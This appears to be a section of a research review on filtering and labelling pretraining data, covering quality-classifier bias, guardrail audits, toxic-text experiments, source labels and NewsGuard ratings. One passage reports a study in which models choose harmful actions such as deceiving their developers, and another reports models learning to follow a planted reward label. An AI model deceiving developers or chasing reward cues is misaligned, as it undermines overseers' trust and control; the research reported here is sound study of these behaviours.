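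To compare the scores with human judgements of quality, Gururangan and colleagues also scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference between the two groups. With this many articles, they could have missed a small difference but not a large one. A site that imitates the style of professional news can therefore pass the filter whether or not its stories are true.

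The filter's scores matched other standards of quality no better. Its scores for 12,100 essays from an English-language exam correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. They depended far more on the exam question, and essays about misleading advertisements scored especially high. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than the self-published novels in a collection called BookCorpus.

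### Changing the reference set

If a classifier's scores mostly measure resemblance to the reference set, a different set should favor different text. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AboutMe* on 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. They used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Four of the filters were quality classifiers that differed only in their reference sets.

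In the table, "kept" is the share of a group's pages that a filter would keep if it kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, and "removed" is the share it would remove if it removed only the bottom tenth. If a filter favored no group, both figures would be 10% for every group.

| Reference set | Topic most often kept | Role most often kept | Role most often removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit | news and media, 27% | correspondent, 38% | home inspector, 33% |
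| Pages popular on Reddit | news and media, 32% | game developer, 43% | home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | news and media, 28% | correspondent, 32% | quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | research and universities, 26% | laureate, 35% | wedding planner, 21% |

A game developer's website is more like Wikipedia articles or the pages that Reddit users link to than a wedding planner's is, but it is not obviously better written. The value judgement in a quality filter is the choice of reference set, and the rest of the procedure applies that choice to billions of pages.

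Some results surprised the researchers. They expected organisations, which can pay for editors, to do better than individuals, but nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often. Many of these pages are short product listings. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower on the quality classifiers, though the relationship was small, and a country's scores were not significantly related to the size of its economy.

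A filter's choices depend on how it compares pages with the reference set, as well as on the set itself. *CCNet* (2019) describes a filter that ranks web pages by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts their words. When Lucy and colleagues tried this method, its ranking of topics correlated at only 0.38 with the ranking from the classifier trained on Wikipedia. The method scored legal pages highest and fashion pages lowest.

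Language filters, which are meant only to find English text, also excluded pages from some regions more than others. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages contained a second language, and others had so many foreign names that the software did not identify them as English. Ziems and colleagues add that language identification is also unreliable for minority dialects.

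Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in a row. They also point out that some owners of web pages would rather keep them out of training data, so exclusion is not always a loss.

### The reference sets of newer filters

Newer filters have moved away from Wikipedia. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports training the DCLM classifier on 400,000 examples, half of them random web pages. The other half, the examples of good text, consisted of the highest-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and software-written examples of an assistant following instructions. The filter keeps the top-scoring tenth of web pages. A 2025 method goes further by selecting pages that resemble the questions in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models (*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*).

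*Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the choices of the DCLM classifier and FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier on one Common Crawl snapshot. Only 368 web domains were among the top 1,000 sources of high-scoring pages for both classifiers.

Developers choose text this way because models trained on it do better on benchmarks. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which uses ten current classifiers, defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining and explicitly distinguishes this from a page's intrinsic quality. The value judgement then lies in the choice of benchmarks. If no benchmark tests whether a model understands a dialect, developers see no reward for including pages in that dialect.

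In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American English appears in 12 corpora. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu (15,907 of 1.8 billion documents). They also ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of texts in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American English. Two of the three exceptions had been trained with Wikipedia as a reference, so using formal text as a reference does not always make a filter more likely to remove the dialect. The texts in African American English were also shorter on average, which may explain part of the gap, since longer pages tend to score higher.

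Removing fewer of these texts would not necessarily give a model a better picture of the dialect. Three annotators who were native speakers judged samples from C4 that software had labelled African American English. They often found no trace of the dialect, and some samples were only lists of rappers' names. Of the texts that did show features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker, including some advertisements in which companies imitated it. The C4 word list did remove many offensive and stereotyped texts, as intended. The annotators still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes, although they agreed very little about which ones.

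### Women and men in filtered text

Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured whose mentions the filters removed. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each crawl sample, looked up each person's gender and origin in the database Wikidata, and ran seven filters. The table gives the share of mentions that four of these filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

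| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, WebText as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed women more often than men. Much of this gap probably comes from pornography, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. Few developers would want those pages back, but removing them leaves fewer women in the corpus.

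The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more. They were also poor at finding toxic language. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The one trained on WebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. It is therefore risky to assume that text rated as high quality is also harmless. The developers of the open Swiss model Apertus ran toxicity classifiers in nine languages, but not on text that an educational filter had already selected (*Apertus* (2025)). That may be sound, because educational filters are much stricter than the two classifiers Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, but the results of those tests do not support it.

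### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Some developers also check text while the chatbot is in use. They use guardrails, which are separate models that block user requests or chatbot answers they classify as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin.

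The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and the academic model MD-Judge. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, except for HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

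| Sentences mentioning | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 5.4 | 66.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
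| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people. They also flagged women more often than men. The paper's figures are more mixed than its conclusion that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Hatebase and Dolma flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary people less often than men.

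Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the figures do not describe the web as a whole. In the earlier test on the same month's crawl, the Shutterstock list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions. Starting from flagged sentences can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the four filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 50 of 1,000 about another, and the Shutterstock list flags 8 of the 10 and 25 of the 50. A table like the one above would show 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although the list removed about three times as many sentences about the second.

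The four filters' rates should also add up to at least 100% for each group if every sentence in the set was flagged by at least one filter. For men they add up to 76.9%, and the paper does not explain the gap. The earlier count of named people independently supports the finding about women, and Dodge and colleagues' work on C4 suggests a similar pattern for LGBTQ+ people. The exact ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 is less certain.

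The Central American rates are so close to 100% that they may reflect a few sources rather than the region. A handful of adult sites repeating similar sentences about Central American women could produce such rates. The paper's margins of error would not reveal such repetition, because they treat every sentence as independent.

The guardrails often agreed with the Shutterstock list of sexual words. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The list scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard, while the other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. People whom the list excludes from the corpus may therefore be treated similarly when the chatbot is in use.

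Filters also let through text that guardrails block. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. More than two thirds of the sentences Llama Guard flagged concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the four filters were not designed to detect. Three quarters of those MD-Judge flagged fell under toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which three of the filters do target. Of the sentences Qwen3Guard flagged, it classed 22.8% as politically sensitive.

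Finally, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The students also wanted to keep political opinions, including a claim that Democrats let in foreigners to gain voters. All three guardrails had classified that claim as unsafe.

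The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample contains more doubtful cases than a crawl would, and the 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in normal use. The two students gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, because two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. They also judged similar texts differently, marking some sex work advertisements for removal as degrading but keeping others because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the corpus. A larger and more varied group of readers might judge the sentences differently, and the audit covers only English.

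## What removing, adding or labelling text does to a model

To measure a filter's effect on a model, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in their training text and compare them. Training is expensive, so nearly all such experiments use models far smaller than current chatbots. Some results change with model size.

### Deleting toxic sentences

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran one of the few controlled tests of deleting text from training data. They trained small models similar to BERT on the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to build good models from about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard or read. The corpus contains 100 million words from speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia articles and similar text. One training run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more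 than 500 hours for BERT.

Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences clearly lowered the model's bias score and slightly weakened its language skills. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences weakened its skills just as much but lowered bias less. Less text makes a weaker model, and weaker models tend to have lower bias scores, so this comparison was needed to show that the extra drop in bias came from removing toxic sentences rather than from shrinking the corpus.

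The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. Skills improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama's own biases entered the corpus. Another possible reason is that the polite versions still contained the insulting claims about groups.

The bias score is the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet results. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with different seeds, though they did so for one other. Ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds varied by up to four points on CrowS-Pairs, so chance may explain part of the gap. To check whether the small model can stand in for BERT, Trhlik and colleagues applied six existing bias-reduction methods to both models. The resulting changes in bias and skill matched closely between the two, with a correlation of 0.98. However, all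 six methods adjust an already trained model, so the match is only indirect evidence that the two would respond alike to changes in the pretraining corpus.

Deletion had clearer drawbacks in larger models. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights on differently filtered text. Removing pages that Perspective API scored as toxic made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it, which matters if a developer wants to use them to moderate a forum. The strictest filter kept 61% of C4 and lowered scores on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. The smaller corpus may explain some of that loss, but it doesn't explain all of the results, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised question-answering scores by 1.7% and produced the models best at recognising toxicity.

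A quality filter had the opposite effect, improving question answering but making the models' output more toxic. Books may be part of the reason, because the quality classifier rates them highly and they contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources in The Pile. But removing the highest-rated text also made the output more toxic, so books can't be the whole explanation.

### Why some toxic text can help

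In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to a model's training data. They trained versions of Olmo 1B, which has about a billion weights, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. Every version had the same amount of C4, but the share of 4chan posts ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points.

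They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. The researchers recorded activations for toxic and harmless sentences and found the direction that best separated the two. As the model wrote, they shifted its activations away from the toxic side in 30 of its attention heads, which are small components within its layers.

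The table gives Perspective API's toxicity scores for the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups of people.

| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
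| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The first row fits the BabyLM result, since more toxic text made the untreated model worse. The other rows show models after a correction, where those that had seen 4chan did better. The two studies are therefore compatible, because deleting toxic text improves a model that nobody corrects afterwards, while keeping some of it can make a correction more effective. Trhlik and colleagues tested preferences for stereotypes, whereas Li and colleagues tested openly offensive output.

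Li and colleagues explain their result by how a model represents concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If v is the direction of a concept, with length 1, then

entanglement of concept i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech, and the model starts to sound stilted. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, a rare pattern was highly entangled with others but became less so as it appeared more often in the training data.

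The evidence from the Olmo models is weaker. When 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations recognised toxic sentences only about one percentage point more accurately on average. The gain was larger in a few attention heads, which may be enough for steering, since it uses only the best heads.

Strong steering also damages the model. It raised the average penalty on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability of the right token fell from 7.3% to 4.0%. Weak steering barely changed the penalty of the model trained with 4chan posts, yet left it less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again.

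The experiment doesn't show that developers should stop filtering. The added posts improved the results of training on example answers, a standard part of post-training, by less than two points. Perspective API detects open hostility, so its scores measure little of the hidden prejudice that survives post-training. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without steering and get more toxic text.

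### Adding text instead of deleting it

A developer can also leave biased sentences in the corpus and add others to balance them. In the BabyLM corpus, male words such as "he" and "father" make up 2.07% of the text and female words 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy with the gender reversed, so "the nurse said that she was tired" also appeared with "he". If "she" followed "the nurse said that" in 90 of 100 cases, adding the reversed copies would lower the best prediction for the probability of "she" from 0.9 to 0.5.

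The copies made the corpus 59% larger. The model learned some grammar more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its bias score, which had risen during ordinary training, stopped rising. Duplicating an equal number of random sentences lowered skill as much but reduced bias only a little. Training with four different seeds gave similar results.

However, part of the improvement comes from the test's design. Many CrowS-Pairs items compare two sentences that differ only in the group they name, and adding reversed copies makes the two versions equally common in the training text. The method also adds false or absurd statements, such as "he gave birth to twins". If nine in ten nurses are women, a model trained on the balanced corpus will represent the profession less accurately, although many people would still prefer a chatbot to be equally likely to write "he" or "she" about an unknown nurse.

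In another experiment, a language model rewrote the corpus by randomly changing references to gender and race. The rewritten text reduced bias more than the reversed copies did and slightly improved the skills of the model trained on it. Trhlik and colleagues think the greater variety of wording and groups explains these results.

The largest experiment with added text tested a different kind of behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and varied only what the corpus contained about AI systems. They then gave the models thousands of questions in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

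| Corpus | Questions matched by added texts | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Language models wrote the added stories, news articles and research papers, which describe situations like those in the first set of questions. The effect carried over to new situations in the second set, which had no matching texts. Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing text, and it didn't require finding every bad page.

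The difference persisted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the mechanism Li and colleagues describe may explain this.

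Nobody has shown that adding one percent of text would reduce social prejudice in a model as much. The conduct of AI assistants is a narrow subject, so a few billion tokens can outweigh much of what the web contains about it. But gender appears in nearly every kind of text, and balancing it took many more additions, even in the small BabyLM corpus.

### Replacing the crawl with a small corpus

A more radical proposal is to stop relying on web crawls. In *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, Torrielli (2024) argues that bias and toxicity come mainly from uncurated web data, and that developers should use carefully chosen, high-quality datasets rather than stronger content filters. An advantage of this approach is that people can examine a small corpus and explain why each source is in it, but Torrielli offers no experiment to support the proposal.

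The BabyLM corpus draws on sources chosen to resemble what a child might hear or read, but classifiers marked 3.12% of its sentences as toxic. They marked 0.95% in a collection of Wikipedia articles and books that Trhlik and colleagues assembled to resemble BERT's training data. When the researchers checked 200 of the flagged BabyLM sentences, most were toxic, and some contained racist slurs. Sentences therefore need checking even when their sources seem suitable. A cleaner corpus does not prevent bias either, since BERT learned stereotypes from Wikipedia and books alone.

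Longpre and colleagues trained models on The Pile with one source removed at a time and tested each model on 27 sets of questions. Removing Common Crawl, which made up 27% of the text, lowered scores by 4.8% on average, more than removing any other source. It hurt answers to academic questions more than removing academic papers did. Books made up only 7% of the text, but removing them lowered scores by 2.7%. The choice of curated sources also affected the toxicity of the models' output, which fell by 6.2% without books and rose by 4.2% without Wikipedia.

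A long training run on a small corpus also has to repeat the text many times. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.04%, of Olmo 3's final training mix. A model trained on that text alone for as long as Olmo 3 would have to go through it about 2,500 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research that found the benefit of repetition shrinks after about four passes.

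### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter only required a few common English words and kept 50.4% of the sample. The strictest, the full DCLM pipeline with its quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text.

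The smallest model, with 15 million weights, generally did better when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a large model soon had nothing new to learn from them, and the discarded pages still contained useful information.

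The researchers also shuffled the words of other web pages and added these pages to the training data, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. With enough training, a large model with 330 million weights did better with most of these additions than without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so it provides some evidence that the two are related. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text in components that interfere little with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to do this.

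Filtering still saves today's developers computing power. The larger the sample of text, the longer a model had to train before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would give better results than RefinedWeb, one of the filtered versions, at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, and they extrapolated the estimate from much smaller experiments.

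The result also provides little evidence about bias or truth. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured the average prediction penalty on C4, educational web pages and synthetic textbook-style texts, and that penalty also falls when a model gets better at predicting a stereotype or a popular falsehood. They did not test for prejudice or do any post-training.

They expect false statements that look like good text to do harm at any size. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. To see how common such text is, they searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For world religions, an average of 5.89 pages per question supported the correct answer and none contradicted it. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported it and 0.23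 contradicted it, so about one in 13 of these pages was wrong.

Those exam questions have settled answers that few people have a reason to dispute. The check doesn't cover elections, wars or vaccine side effects, topics on which governments and campaigners publish many false claims, often in the style of ordinary news.

The shuffling experiment shows why well-written false articles are a special problem. The model trained on shuffled pages lost its advantage when predicting the first word of a page, because signs of shuffling only appear after a few words. A well-written false article may contain no such sign anywhere, but its web address could provide one.

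### Labelling text with its source

In ordinary pretraining, a model reads a page without any information about where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. The training software calculated the penalty only on the document's own tokens, which became

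−log p(next token | source, the tokens before it)

Suppose 900 encyclopaedia pages state that the moon landing was "real" and 100 pages from a hoax site state that it was "staged". Without source labels, the best prediction gives "staged" a probability of 10% on every page. With them, that probability is close to 0% for the encyclopaedias and close to 100% for the hoax site. The model still learns the hoax claim, but associates it with the hoax site.

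When a user asks about the moon landing without naming a source, the model averages over possible sources, and the probability of "staged" may return to about 10%. Labels therefore leave the falsehood in place, but they let whoever runs the model request the kind of text found on a particular site.

Gao and colleagues labelled the first 90% of the training text with its web addresses and left the last 10% unlabelled, so that the model would also work without an address. A model trained entirely on labelled text averaged 50.3 on ten tests when given no address, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. When the last 10% was unlabelled, a model with 1.6 billion weights scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

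Adding an address to the question also changed the answers. On a quiz of everyday knowledge, the model got 60.9% right when a trivia site's address came before the question and 53.6% when 4chan's did. When the model wrote freely after Wikipedia's address, its text was only a fraction as toxic as usual. The address also helped an ordinary model, though less. The researchers did not test stereotypes or disputed political claims, and Wikipedia's formal style might lower toxicity without changing the model's underlying associations.

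Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well on the ten tests. The benefit apparently comes from marking which documents belong together, not from the meaning of a name like "wikipedia.org". The model can learn from the documents what kind of text each site publishes, so nobody has to rate the sites first.

Labels that only sort sources into good, doubtful and bad may be too coarse to speed up a model's learning. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of label on educational web pages. Models trained with full web addresses or finely graded quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. A score with only three levels made no noticeable difference, and combining addresses with fine scores brought no lasting gain. These scores measured educational value, so reliability ratings might behave differently.

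When the labels came after the document and the model had to predict them, however, the three-level score helped slightly more than the fine-grained one. Fan and colleagues also cite research showing that the benefit of labels depends on prompt length. One such study, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), used artificial languages to test whether labels are useful in general.

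Developers already label the text used to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes putting the content type, language, subject and source before each training text. The stated purpose is to make learning more efficient, not to reduce bias.

Labels can also mark an unwanted quality, such as toxicity. Li and colleagues tested two methods from 2023 that attach a toxicity rating to each text during pretraining, then prompt the model for non-toxic text when it is used. On the ToxiGen prompts, the methods reduced toxicity from the untreated model's score of 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second set of prompts, taken from ordinary web text, they reduced it only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

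### Learning which sources to believe

Labels would be more useful if a model learned to believe some sources more than others, even when a question names no source. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found a small effect of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

Researchers replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases such as "xyz" and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. The first stage contained statements identifying the person behind each alias, along with separate questions and answers about the alias. Each statement began with one of two random strings, standing for two sources. Statements from the reliable source matched the answers, so if one identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" described a queen. Statements from the unreliable source never matched, so if one identified "abc"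 as Socrates, the answers about "abc" described somebody else.

The second stage introduced new aliases through statements alone, with no questions that could confirm them. All the statements were correct, and the model learned to predict their wording equally well for both sources. But it later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had come from the reliable source, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source in the second.

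Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Training on an example changes the model's weights in a direction determined by the example's gradient. After the first stage, the changes from a reliable source's statement aligned more closely with the changes that would help the model answer questions about that alias, so learning the statement also improved the answers. The researchers don't know exactly what causes this alignment.

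The effect was small but held across 20 repetitions and was stronger in larger models. But when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better with statements from a source it had never seen before than with those from the reliable one. The experiments used artificial data, so they don't show that a commercial model gives more weight to Reuters than to a hoax site.

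In this experiment, a source is "reliable" if it agrees with the rest of the training text. A model could therefore learn to rely more on a site that repeats a common misconception or a widespread prejudice, and less on an accurate site that contradicts it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of both dangers. In a variant where the source's name matched its accuracy 95% of the time, the model relied more on the name than on whether a particular statement fitted the answers.

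*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) shows how strongly a model can come to depend on a label. Jia and Wu trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions in one test. Without the note, the models still answered most questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The dependence developed even when the note used nonsense words.

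Developers who train models on accurate reliability labels could create the same weakness, because someone who learned the labels' format could put a favourable one on a false page. Models without such training can largely ignore the labels. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers attached reliability labels to corrupted search results and told models to take the labels into account. One model still accepted the false content 78.0% of the time when the label was "Low" and 83.4% when it was "High".

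## How sources are rated for reliability

To filter or label a corpus by reliability, a developer needs a list of site ratings, and somebody has to set the criteria for them. The main lists measure different things, such as accuracy, editorial procedures or independence from a government, so an outlet can do well on one list and badly on another without either list being wrong.

### NewsGuard's nine criteria

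NewsGuard, the company that surveyed which news sites block crawlers, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Publishes no significant amount of false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
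| Corrects its errors openly | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that failed only the two heaviest criteria would score exactly 60 and count as "Credible with Exceptions". However, a site with enough false stories to fail those two would probably fail other criteria too.

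Some of NewsGuard's criteria are easy to check. For example, an established site normally has to publish at least one correction a year to pass the criterion on corrections. Others depend on judgement, above all the one on whether a visitor risks being significantly misled on important topics. NewsGuard admits a weakness in the last criterion on its list, because a good newspaper that withholds its reporters' names for their safety still loses five points.

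If an analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the site for comment before publishing the rating. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review it. Publishers can complain, and NewsGuard publishes the complaints, but it decides itself whether to change anything. In its first year, it gave the Daily Mail's website a bad rating, then said it had been wrong and changed it to a good one, Nieman Lab reported. Downgrades also cause disputes. Maher (2024) reports in *Newsguard downgrades credibility scores for New York Times* that the newspaper lost the perfect score it had held since 2018 in April 2024, and that the British broadcaster GB News, which also lost points, dismissed NewsGuard's methods as "wholly untested".

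NewsGuard's ratings cover more than 35,000 sources, which account for about 95% of online engagement with news in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. NewsGuard takes no money from the sites it rates and earns its income from subscriptions and licences. It aims to review every source at least once a year and says it has hired about 50 journalists as analysts. If both counts are current, each analyst handles about 700 sources a year, or roughly three per working day, so many of the reviews must be quick.

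### China Daily and Newsmax

Since February 2023, NewsGuard has offered AI companies its ratings for training chatbots (NewsGuard, 2023). It now also advertises them for retrieval (NewsGuard, *Detox Your AI*).

The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, criticized this plan in June 2026 in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. It pointed out that NewsGuard gave the state-owned China Daily 44.5 points and the conservative American outlet Newsmax 20. China's state broadcaster CGTN also scored 44.5, while One America News scored 22.5 and The Federalist 17.5. The Free Beacon argued that a model trained on such ratings would treat Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American sources.

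Nearly all of the gap between China Daily and Newsmax comes from the first criterion, worth 22 points, which China Daily passed and Newsmax failed. Without those points, China Daily would score 22.5, close to Newsmax's 20. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, replied that Newsmax had published enough false or misleading claims to fail, while China Daily had not published them often enough. NewsGuard does warn readers about China Daily, including about its denials of abuses against the Uyghurs.

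Skibinski also accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking, because many conservative outlets score well above China Daily. NewsGuard (2024) had answered a similar complaint from an American regulator in a letter. It listed Fox News, the New York Post and National Review among the outlets it rates as credible, and noted that the conservative Washington Examiner scored higher than The New York Times. The Free Beacon itself scores 80 points.

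These examples show that conservative politics alone does not produce a low score, but they don't rule out a smaller bias. The Free Beacon cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets scored higher on average, and counts 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, against six who donated to Republicans. But that gap in scores could come from the raters' politics or from real differences in accuracy, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

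The reply is weaker on missing evidence. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it, and Skibinski conceded that China's control of information may make some of China Daily's false claims impossible to disprove. He defended the rule as far better than guessing, but a government can still raise its own outlets' scores by suppressing evidence. The president of America First Legal, a conservative group, told the Free Beacon that it would be better not to rate Chinese outlets at all. That would leave developers with no guidance on those outlets' pages.

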